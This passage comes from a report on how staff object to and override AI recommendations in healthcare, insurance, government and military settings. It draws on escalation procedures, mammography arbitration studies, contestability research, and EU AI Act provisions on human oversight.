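| Robodebt | Compliance officers, policy staff and lawyers | That averaging was an established practice | Effort that mostly came to nothing | Department heads and ministers |
| nH Predict (alleged, and denied by the company) | Care coordinators | To keep stays within 1% of the prediction | Discipline or dismissal | Coordinators, by approving longer stays, and the physicians who issued denials |
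| UnitedHealth's admission restrictions | Clinical reviewers | To follow the restrictions | The risk of being caught talking to the press | Senior managers |
| Sepsis alert in Nevada | An emergency nurse | To follow the protocol | A disagreement with his supervisor | A doctor |

In all four cases, people close to the work saw the harm. The objections that succeeded reached someone who could stop the harm and had a reason to do so. Gladman's objection reached a more senior lawyer, who would have had to take it to people who had reason to defend the scheme. Differences in personal risk do not explain which objections succeeded, since the lawyers who doubted Robodebt seem to have risked less than the employees who spoke to STAT.

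Like the reports on military strikes, this comparison may exaggerate how often organisations ignore their staff, because governments set up inquiries after disasters and patients sue after an insurer turns them down. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also explains that it had so little direct evidence of some events that it reconstructed them from emails and briefing papers. Its account probably leaves out staff who objected only in conversation and then gave up.

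Inquiries also concentrate on the objections that proved right. Government lawyers may call the case for a programme "weak" fairly often, and some of those programmes will turn out to be lawful. Without a count of those, nobody can say how many lawful programmes a department would delay if it stopped every one that a lawyer doubted. The delay would be short if the department referred the question to an independent lawyer within a week, roughly as Gladman asked. In March 2026, more than nine years after his warning, the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

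## Procedures for raising an objection, and whether they work

Adam Hart, the emergency nurse in Nevada, stopped a dangerous infusion because a doctor happened to be nearby. Hospitals, airlines and factories have procedures meant to make such rescues depend less on luck.

An escalation channel must accept doubts that fall short of proof, reach someone with the power to act, suspend the action in the meantime, protect the person who objected, and report the outcome to them. If the claims office left out any of these, the channel would fail.

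| What is missing | What happens to the reviewer's objection |
|---|---|
| Accepting a doubt | The form requires her to name the rule that the decision breaks. She only knows that the man fell, so she cannot submit it. |
| Power to act | The form goes to the software help desk, which cannot extend anyone's cover. |
| Suspension | A senior nurse agrees with her on Monday, but the cover ended on Friday. |
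| Protection | Her manager counts the objection against her, and she approves the next doubtful case. |
| Reporting back | She never learns whether she was right, so she gives up objecting or keeps making the same mistake. |

The analyst's note about the school at Minab, for example, reached nobody with power over the target list and suspended nothing.

People may also fail to use a channel that works. MDedge's *Improving resident communication* describes a study of 80 critical events among surgical patients. Residents, who are doctors in training, told the senior surgeon about 54 of them and did not report the other 26. The surgeons answered every call and changed the patient's treatment in 18 cases. The unreported events were probably less serious on average, but if even one in ten needed a change of treatment, two or three patients did not get it.

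Protection matters most when the objection annoys somebody powerful. The American Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2013) describes how a nurse questioned a cancer doctor's chemotherapy order and he rebuffed her. She asked the head of the department, who told him to use the correct treatment. When the doctor then berated the nurse, the department head backed her, and the doctor was reprimanded and later apologised. If the department head hadn't backed her then, the patient would still have received the right drugs, but the nurse might have kept quiet the next time.

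### Graded wording and the two-challenge rule

Under the two-challenge rule, which flight crews used first, a co-pilot who twice questions the captain's actions without getting an adequate answer may take the controls. AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, a guide from a US government health agency, adapts the rule for hospitals. Someone who is still worried after asking for clarification must voice the concern at least twice, and the person they challenge must acknowledge it. If the outcome is still unacceptable, the challenger goes to a supervisor, then further up the chain of command, and tells the whole team they have done so. A nurse usually cannot take over from a surgeon, so the hospital version depends on a more senior person answering in time.

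Hospitals also teach staff what to say. In AHRQ's *Tool: CUS*, the speaker moves from "I am concerned" to "I am uncomfortable" and then to "this is a safety issue", giving the reason each time. The Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) lists a similar sequence called ARCC: ask a question, request a change, state a concern, and use the chain of command. Both let people start by expressing mild doubt and become firmer only if nobody responds.

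A fixed phrase only helps if the listener recognises it, and many people prefer to hint. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, 39 maternity staff took part in simulations in which an obstetrician made deliberate errors, and junior staff mostly challenged the errors indirectly. Cancer staff interviewed for *Trade-offs between voice and silence* often used questions and gestures, partly because a patient was listening, and the person they were challenging sometimes missed the point. Senior staff therefore also need training to treat a question like "Are you happy with that dose?" as a possible objection.

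### What training changes

Most of the evidence on training healthcare staff to speak up does not show whether the training changes what they do at work or how many patients come to harm. *Interventions promoting employee “speaking-up” within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 34 studies and found that most had inconclusive results. The vast majority measured staff's perceptions or their behaviour in a classroom or simulation, so they cannot show that anyone spoke up more on a real ward.

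Even in simulations, training doctors to speak up has had mixed results. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* cites an experiment in which anaesthesia residents who learned the two-challenge rule challenged other doctors more often and more effectively. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) also found that residents who had learned to challenge a supervisor did better than residents with only general teamwork training. But in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer and colleagues, 2016), 71 fully qualified anaesthesiologists took a 50-minute workshop, half of them before a simulated operation and half afterwards, and the workshop made no significant difference to how they responded to any of three problems. Habits may be harder to change in doctors who have worked for years, or 50 minutes may be too short.

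These anaesthesiologists mentioned uncertainty about the problem more often than any other hurdle. A rule that staff may object only when they are sure would therefore exclude many of the people the channel is for.

*A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* (2024) tested whether extra practice helps people speak up. All 52 trainee respiratory therapists, from two Canadian colleges, had classes on the "concerned, uncomfortable, safety" wording, and about half also practised it in a computer simulation. Later they watched an anaesthetist repeatedly fail to insert a breathing tube while the patient got worse. They had to challenge him three times to succeed.

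| | Extra practice | No extra practice |
|---|---|---|
| First simulation | 18 of 23 (78%) | 19 of 27 (70%) |
| Second simulation, months later | 9 of 16 (56%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |

Neither difference was significant, though the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. In the second simulation, only 3 of the 34 students used any of the wording they had learned.

In the same simulation, a doctor dropped a sterile line into a bin, took it out and carried on using it. Many students said nothing because they were looking after the ventilator, not because they were afraid to object. They insisted afterwards that they had never seen him do it, even though some had been staring straight at him.

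Results differed much more between the two colleges than between the two groups. In the first simulation, 19 of 20 students at one college succeeded, compared with 18 of 30 at the other. Staff at the more successful college credited an instructor who had encouraged students to challenge authority from the start of the course. This explanation is tentative because it came from informal interviews after the results were known. It fits a study that Jones and colleagues reviewed, in which medical practices set up staff forums for raising concerns. The forums failed at 7 of 25 sites, in each case because a leader would not give up control of the agenda or suppressed criticism.

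### Stopping the work, and dissenting while it continues

In Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they cannot fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that work station. The worker needs no proof or permission to pull the cord, and a false alarm usually does very little harm.

Virginia Mason Medical Center, a hospital in Seattle, adapted this system. According to *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009), employees who see something that could harm a patient must halt the work and report it, which starts an investigation. Making this a duty probably helps, because a nurse who stops a procedure can say she was required to.

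Some of the hospital's leaders expected chaos. "The fear was that we would never get the line started again," the executive Cathie Furman recalls in Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*. The chief executive, Gary Kaplan, went ahead anyway and asked senior colleagues to drop what they were doing whenever an alert came in. Because an executive rather than a supervisor had to respond, each objection reached someone with real power.

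The hospital kept operating despite frequent alerts. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports an average of 879 alerts a month by the end of 2014, or about 29 a day, and a goal of 1,000 a month. Liability claims against the hospital fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015. This is one of the few figures that concern harm and not just behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the alerts made patients safer, because the hospital made other changes in that decade, there was no comparison group, and people may bring fewer claims for reasons unrelated to how many patients were injured.

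*South Korean Nurses’ Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety* found that nurses relied mainly on the official reporting system instead of speaking up directly. A report filed after the shift may protect later patients, but it comes too late to help the patient it concerns.

Government dissent channels have the same limitation. The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971 so that diplomats could disagree with a policy without going through their ambassador. Messages go to the policy planning staff in Washington, and the rules forbid retaliation. The sender should receive a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, but the policy continues in the meantime.

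On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the American embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse. The Taliban took the city on 15 August, before the shorter deadline for a reply, six weeks, had passed. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said he had read the message and responded to it, so the warning did reach the top of the department. But a procedure with a six-week deadline suits arguments about long-term policy, and would be useless to a claims reviewer deciding routine cases.

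### Second readers and arbitration

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, the case automatically goes to other readers for arbitration, so neither reader has to find the courage to raise an objection. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested replacing one of the two human readers with AI. The study used old mammograms from 45,602 women whose later health was known, and 22 readers arbitrated in pairs. The results were about as good as with two human readers. Sensitivity, counting cancers that appeared up to three years later, was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without it, and about 97% of healthy women avoided a recall in both cases.

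The overall result conceals a weakness in how the arbitrators handled the AI's recommendations to recall.

| Whom the AI wanted to recall | Number | Overruled by arbitrators |
|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |
| Women whose cancer doctors found at that screening | About 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Women whose cancer appeared later | About 105 | 80 (76%) |

Arbitrators were good at rejecting false alarms while keeping the cancers that were visible at the time, although the 4% figure is somewhat too favourable because one centre did not arbitrate when both readers wanted a recall. But they rejected the AI's early warnings as often as its false alarms. Some of those warnings were right only by luck, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose location was known. In other cases it had marked the right spot but the arbitrators could not see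 why, so the quality of arbitration depends on the evidence the arbitrator receives.

A second reader can also check every AI decision, not just the disputed ones. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after either an AI or another radiologist had marked them. Across both kinds of first reader, they corrected 213 of 446 wrong readings (a hit rate of 48%) and wrongly changed 68 of 1,314 right ones (a false-refusal rate of 5%).

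The radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading if it came from the AI rather than a person, mainly because they dismissed the AI's false alarms. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI (19.1%, compared with 13.6% when they didn't, by the researchers' measure). Labelling the source takes almost no effort, so it is worth copying, though a study of four radiologists can't show how well it would work elsewhere. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% correct, compared with 85.0% when a person did), because the AI raised too many false alarms for the radiologists to remove.

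Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, tested a tie-breaking procedure like the one Berger and colleagues simulated, in which a second clinician settles any disagreement between the first clinician and the AI. The researchers applied it to answers that clinicians had already given in four studies and compared the share of correct decisions with that of other arrangements.

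| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician sees advice at once | Clinician decides, then sees advice | Second clinician settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | Not tested | 88% | 89% |
| Endoscopy | 77% | 82% | Not tested | 80% | 85% |
| Heart tracings | 54% | 70% | 82% | 66% | 63% |

The second clinician gave the best results on three tasks, though the lead on spine X-rays was not significant, and the worst result of any arrangement with AI on heart tracings. A short formula explains most of this. If clinicians are right with probability H, the AI is right with probability A, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability:

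HA + (1 − H)AH + H(1 − A)H

The first term covers cases where the first clinician and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the first clinician is wrong, the AI is right, and the second clinician sides with the AI. The third covers cases where the AI is wrong and both clinicians are right. The formula gives an accuracy of 87% for knee scans and 64% for heart tracings, close to the simulated results. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, clinicians must be right about 60% of the time before this arrangement beats the AI alone. The people reading heart tracings were right only 54% of the time, so a second reader was poor at settling disagreements between the first reader and the AI.

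### A doubtful sepsis alert at night

An invented case shows how these procedures could fit together. At 2:10 a.m., a hospital's AI system flags a 74-year-old woman for probable sepsis and recommends blood tests, an antibiotic and two litres of fluid. The night nurse knows that the woman has severe heart failure and sees that she is already short of breath. That much fluid could flood her lungs. But she also has a fever, and she may well have an infection, as the alert suggests.

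| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:12 | The nurse presses "query" beside the fluids. The software suspends that order only, so she takes the blood tests and gives the antibiotic. |
| 2:13 | She phones the ward doctor and says, "I'm concerned about the two litres, because she has heart failure." He is busy and tells her to follow the alert. |
| 2:15 | She tries again: "I'm uncomfortable giving it. She's already breathless, and this is a safety issue. Please examine her first." He cannot come for an hour. |
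| 2:16 | She tells him that she is calling the senior doctor on duty, and does so. |
| 2:25 | The senior doctor examines the patient, orders a quarter of a litre, and asks the nurse to check her breathing before giving any more. |
| Next evening | The hospital's safety lead tells the nurse and the ward doctor what the tests showed. |

The disputed order was on hold for 13 minutes. If the senior doctor had not answered within five minutes, the switchboard would have called the emergency team. The log records the alert and the data behind it, the nurse's reason in her own words, the time of each call, what the software suspended and for how long, and the doctor's decision. Staff later add whether the patient had sepsis and whether the fluids would have been safe, so the hospital can count both useful and needless objections.

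The nurse questioned only the fluids, so the rest of the recommendation, including the antibiotic, went ahead. If a single "hold" button had stopped everything, she would have had to choose between the risk from the fluids and the risk from delaying the antibiotic.

An hour later, the system gives the same alert for a man whose blood pressure has collapsed. The nurse doubts this one too, because he has no fever and a painkiller might have caused the drop. This time, waiting is riskier than treating him. If he is in septic shock, even a short delay could kill him, whereas a healthy heart can cope with a little unnecessary fluid, and she can stop the infusion after a few minutes. She should start the fluids and, unless he is allergic to it, the antibiotic while the doctor is on the way.

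The default should therefore depend on whether a few minutes of delay or a few minutes of the recommended treatment would do more harm. Senior doctors should settle this in advance for each kind of order and patient, so that a nurse does not have to decide it alone.

### Whether easy escalation would flood reviewers

If objecting is easy, senior staff may receive more objections than they can handle. Arbitration increases when AI is added to the process. In the study by Warren, Venton and colleagues, arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283, and more than doubled at one of the two centres. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a similar rise of 60%.

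Total reading time still fell by an estimated 40% in the first study and 32% in the second, even with each arbitration counted as five ordinary readings. The saving came from replacing one of the two readers with AI, so an insurer that only added an escalation channel would not get it. The extra arbitration work also falls on fewer people, because some centres let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate.

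A screening service in Aberdeen provides a better test, because it added a review without removing any readers. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system alongside the usual two readers for 10,889 women. When the AI wanted to recall a woman whom the readers had cleared, two or three people looked again. This happened 1,345 times in about seven months. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers that the service would otherwise have missed.

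Most of the extra reviews (63%) took 30 seconds or less. Together they took at most about 18 hours, counting each review at the top of its recorded time range. They increased the number of readings by 6%. With a stricter setting, the AI would have raised fewer objections and increased the readings by 4%, but the reviewers would have found 10 extra cancers instead of 11.

A mammogram is unusually quick to review because most of the evidence is on the screen. Suppose a senior nurse at the insurer needs five minutes to review each objection. In the decision model, the claims reviewer saw about 58 warning signs per 1,000 files when her false-refusal rate was 5%. If the reviewer escalated them all, the senior nurse would need just under five hours for every 1,000 files, compared with the 17 hours the reviewer spends on them. At a false-refusal rate of 10%, the senior nurse would need nearly nine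 hours. Better information on the reviewer's screen would therefore reduce the load more safely than a longer objection form, which would discourage good objections along with bad ones.

The senior nurse should review cases in order of how soon the harm would occur, so a patient whose cover ends on Friday comes before one whose cover ends next week. If she cannot reach a case in time, the patient's cover should continue until she does. The insurer would then pay for its own delays, which would give it a reason to employ enough senior nurses.

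## Contestability research and legal rights to refuse

An insurer can abolish a good escalation channel a year after setting it up, so a legal right to object would protect claims reviewers better. Contestability researchers have tried to work out what such a right should include, but most have had patients in mind, and a reviewer's position differs from a patient's in important ways.

### Contestability by design

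The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people contest certain decisions made by a computer alone and ask for a human to intervene. In 2019 the legal scholar Marco Almada argued that developers should plan for such challenges from the start, an approach he called contestability by design. People affected by a system would debate its data and assumptions before anyone used it, and could appeal its decisions afterwards. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes his bare minimum, that "users and third parties" can effectively seek human intervention in a given decision.

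*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions about Australia's draft AI ethics framework, mostly from academics and companies. The submitters disagreed on whether contestability is valuable in itself or only as a means to fairness and accountability, but they described similar steps. A person learns that a decision exists and that they can contest it, receives an explanation that gives them grounds, finds a clear route to a review, and gets a new decision. No submission described the route to a review in detail.

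Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed the research and drew out five features of a contestable system:

- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour
- interactive control over decisions
- explanations
- ways to request human review
- tools for outside scrutiny

They added six practices for developers, such as monitoring the system after launch. Interactive control is mainly for the staff who operate the system, who might override a decision or, if they cannot, add facts missing from the data. The claims reviewer could enter "fell on Tuesday" and see whether the date changed, which would be much quicker than arguing about the Friday date.

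Nobody has shown that contestable systems let fewer harmful decisions through. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) acknowledges that the framework "has not been validated", and *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have evaluated little of the knowledge about contestability with practitioners.

The steps carry over well from the patient to the reviewer, because both need grounds for objecting, evidence, someone with the power to reconsider, and a reply. They may also give up for the same reasons. *Designing for Contestation* describes a survey of social media users in which 245 people had chosen not to appeal a platform's decision. Some did not know how, and others expected no response.

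The patient usually appeals after the insurer has ended his cover. The reviewer can object before that happens, but she prevents the harm only if her objection suspends the decision. She also answers to an employer, so unlike the patient, she may risk her job by objecting. If the insurer rejects the patient's appeal, he may be able to go to an outside body, while the reviewer can usually turn only to her own managers.

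The standard of argument should differ too. Alfrink and colleagues summarise Sarra's view that contesting a decision requires an "articulate act of defense", not just an opinion. That may suit a formal appeal, but a reviewer with one minute and a worrying note can't be expected to write a defence, and if she had to, most of her useful doubts would go unreported.

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* proposes systems that explain their reasoning step by step and assess people's grounds for contesting it. Such a system could help if it recalculated the date to account for the fall. But it should not be able to reject her objection, because it would then be judging a complaint about its own recommendation.

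### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists five things that a high-risk AI system must enable its human overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for the claims reviewer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and spot malfunctions | She knows that it does not read scanned notes |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training covers the tendency to over-rely on the system |
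| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that Friday is a prediction from similar patients, and that nobody has assessed this man |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Her "hold" button works |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt a faulty run of recommendations |

The fourth ability comes closest to a right to refuse, but the Act makes it a requirement for how companies supply the system. The Act does not expressly protect an employee whose manager punishes her for exercising that ability. The second ability may achieve little, since students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues followed wrong alerts despite a similar warning.

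For systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

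This last duty could give an internal objection legal force. If several reviewers reported that the system kept missing recent falls, their employer would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to suspect a risk, particularly if it had stored the reports. But Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A reviewer given one minute per case could argue that she lacks "necessary support", and a regulator or court would have to decide whether she was right.

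The Act may not cover her. It classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who receives benefits or healthcare, so it would probably cover a European public health insurer's claims system. Whether it covers a private insurer's claims system is less clear, because the list of high-risk uses includes private health insurance only for assessing risks and setting prices. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

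These rules do not yet apply. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits, now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Those for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market get further leeway.

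The GDPR applies now, but its right to human intervention covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer might try to avoid it by having someone click "approve". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends looking at the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A reviewer's inability to realistically refuse a recommendation may therefore be evidence that the person affected has a right to a real review.

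### Twelve mistaken assumptions

In its 2025 report on human oversight, the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists twelve assumptions it considers mistaken and gives an example of each.

| Assumption | Example against it |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
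| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Wrong suggestions misled radiologists reading mammograms |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool's predictions of reoffending |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change England's exam-grading algorithm in 2020 |
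| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control system |
| Operators have suitable ways to override | Polish job counsellors lacked time, training and clear guidelines |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
| Oversight makes up for a system's faults | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM Watson's cancer recommendations |
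| Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training in reading a violence risk score |
| Operators are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Robodebt staff worked under targets that put volume before accuracy |

"Mistaken" here is best read as "unsafe to take for granted", because the EDPS goes on to recommend explanations and confidence scores, which would make little sense if they never helped. Its Robodebt example is questionable, since the Royal Commission found that some staff wanted to stop the false debts but could not.

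A study by the EU's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS describes, provides better evidence about intentions. In experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A company that wants discriminatory results could therefore get them while complying with every item on Article 14's list.

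The EDPS recommends training operators with examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. This is more specific than the general awareness that Article 14 calls for, and an insurer could build such a course from its own closed files.

### Soldiers and unlawful orders

Soldiers have the best-known legal duty to refuse. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, someone who commits a war crime on orders escapes responsibility only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The United States has not joined the court, but its military courts apply a similar test. Obedience is no defence if the soldier knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William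 Calley of murder at My Lai although he said he had been following orders.

The manifest unlawfulness test works for an order to shoot captive villagers, because anyone can see that the order is wrong. An AI recommendation to strike a building is rarely so obviously wrong. It comes with coordinates, a military label and perhaps a confidence score, and if the building is actually a school, the screen may not show it. The strike could be a terrible mistake without being manifestly unlawful to the person who launches it.

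Refusing an order on a mere doubt also puts the soldier at legal risk, because American military law generally presumes that orders are lawful. An officer who thinks there is a 14% chance that a target is a school has an excellent reason to ask for a check, but if she refuses outright, she will probably have disobeyed a lawful order. She needs a right to have the target checked before the strike, which the rule on manifestly unlawful orders does not give her.

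The duty to verify targets is more useful here. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that commanders who use AI to help select targets must assess the reliability of the AI system as well as the target itself, and that a human decision-maker is not enough if opaque software filtered the information. This is one scholar's reading of the law, but it puts the duty on commanders, who have the power to order a check.

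The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, last revised in January 2023 as far as public versions show, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. It covers weapons, so it has little bearing on planning software that recommends targets to people.

International rules may follow. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014, but have long disagreed over whether any rules should be legally binding. Rules about weapons that act alone could still fail to cover an officer who approves an AI's recommendation.

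### Clinicians and whistleblowers

Some American health laws limit what an algorithm can decide. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told private insurers in the programme that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care in a nursing facility. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, goes further. In the health plans it covers, only a physician or another competent licensed professional may decide that care is not medically necessary, and they must consider the patient's own circumstances.

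Under either rule, the man with the broken hip would have a strong argument against an insurer that relied on the prediction alone. But these rules govern how insurers reach decisions about patients, so a physician could have sole legal authority over a denial and still have a manager who counts how often she disagrees with the software.

Under a Texas law written without AI in mind, a nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would violate her duty to a patient can request a review by a committee of her peers, and her employer may not punish her for asking. This suits AI recommendations well because she does not have to prove that she is right. The law also shields her from discipline by the nursing board if she carries out the assignment while the review is pending. The patient could therefore still receive the treatment she objected to, so a hospital would also need a way to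 suspend it.

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing, which is different from declining to carry out a decision. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models if they report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A claims reviewer at an insurer would have to rely instead on general laws that protect employees who report illegal conduct.

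The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it applies to workers at companies that use AI as well as those that build it. But a caseworker whose employer gives her no time to review its AI system's recommendations cannot yet report a breach of Article 26, because that duty does not start until December 2027. Even then, the directive will protect her if she reports her employer, but may not protect her if she refuses to process the files.

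### Who takes the blame

Fear of a lawsuit can lead a clinician to follow or reject AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) by asking 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, participants showed no similar leniency towards doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care. A doctor worried about being sued therefore has a reason to accept standard advice but little extra reason to reject unusual advice.

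Radiologists may face stronger pressure. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. The 73% fell to about 49% when jurors also learned how often the AI's alarms were false. A hospital that measures its system's false alarms could therefore help staff decide when to overrule it and protect those who do so reasonably.

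Both studies asked about patients who had come to harm. Jurors never see the thousands of false alarms that a radiologist rightly dismissed, and the claims manager never sees the unsafe discharges that did not happen. Mock jurors also read a short summary on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts and better evidence of what a cautious clinician might fear.

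People with much less control than a doctor can become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame when a technology they work with fails. The EDPS cites her comparison with a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, whereas the moral one protects the technology. After a self-driving Uber crashed in Arizona in 2018, investigators criticised both the distracted safety driver and Uber's failure to guard against distraction. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but so was Uber, which had relied on one person to watch a car that rarely required her to intervene.

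Giving people a larger role in the decision does not fully solve this. Chiodo and colleagues argue that as a person and a system exchange more information, the result becomes easier to understand but responsibility for it becomes harder to assign. If the reviewer answers ten questions before the system chooses Friday, a court may struggle to separate her mistakes from the system's. She is still better off than if she had only two buttons and took all the blame, provided that the log records what the system asked and what it left out.

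### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Rules that require human oversight of algorithms could make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that people generally cannot provide the oversight expected of them, so the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the people operating the algorithms.

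Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming American policymakers' default safeguard for AI in government. The promise of a human check can still make it easier to approve a system that would otherwise look too risky. Because a caseworker will review each refusal, a benefits office might buy software that wrongly refuses one applicant in ten, then give the caseworker 400 refusals a day.

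Green's first claim does not hold for all oversight. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores when they had correct records and time to read them, and experienced radiology residents rejected nearly all the wrong advice in an easy test. But this variation supports his main worry, because a law that only requires "a human" treats the screeners and the overworked caseworker alike.

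Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a high-risk AI system remains high-risk even when a person takes part in the decision, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Adding a reviewer would therefore not exempt a company from the EU AI Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

A better reply to Green is his own proposal to require proof that the oversight works. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence for any human oversight it planned. The public would then review and approve the case. The EDPS similarly recommends regular outside audits of both the people and the software. It also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations publish tests of how well their oversight performs.

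The AI Act requires providers to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but it doesn't require anyone to state how many of the system's errors overseers catch. A regulator could ask for this hit rate and the false-refusal rate, both measured on closed files with known outcomes and under normal time limits. The benefits office would then have to show how many errors its caseworker catches at 400 refusals a day, and either give her more time or stop counting her as a safeguard.

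Someone outside the agency would have to write such a test, since the agency could plant errors that anyone would spot. If the caseworker catches only half of the software's errors, the agency should not keep claiming that she makes it safe. But scrapping the software helps applicants only if the staff who replace it make fewer mistakes. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm they overruled, so a regulator would also need to test decisions made without the software.
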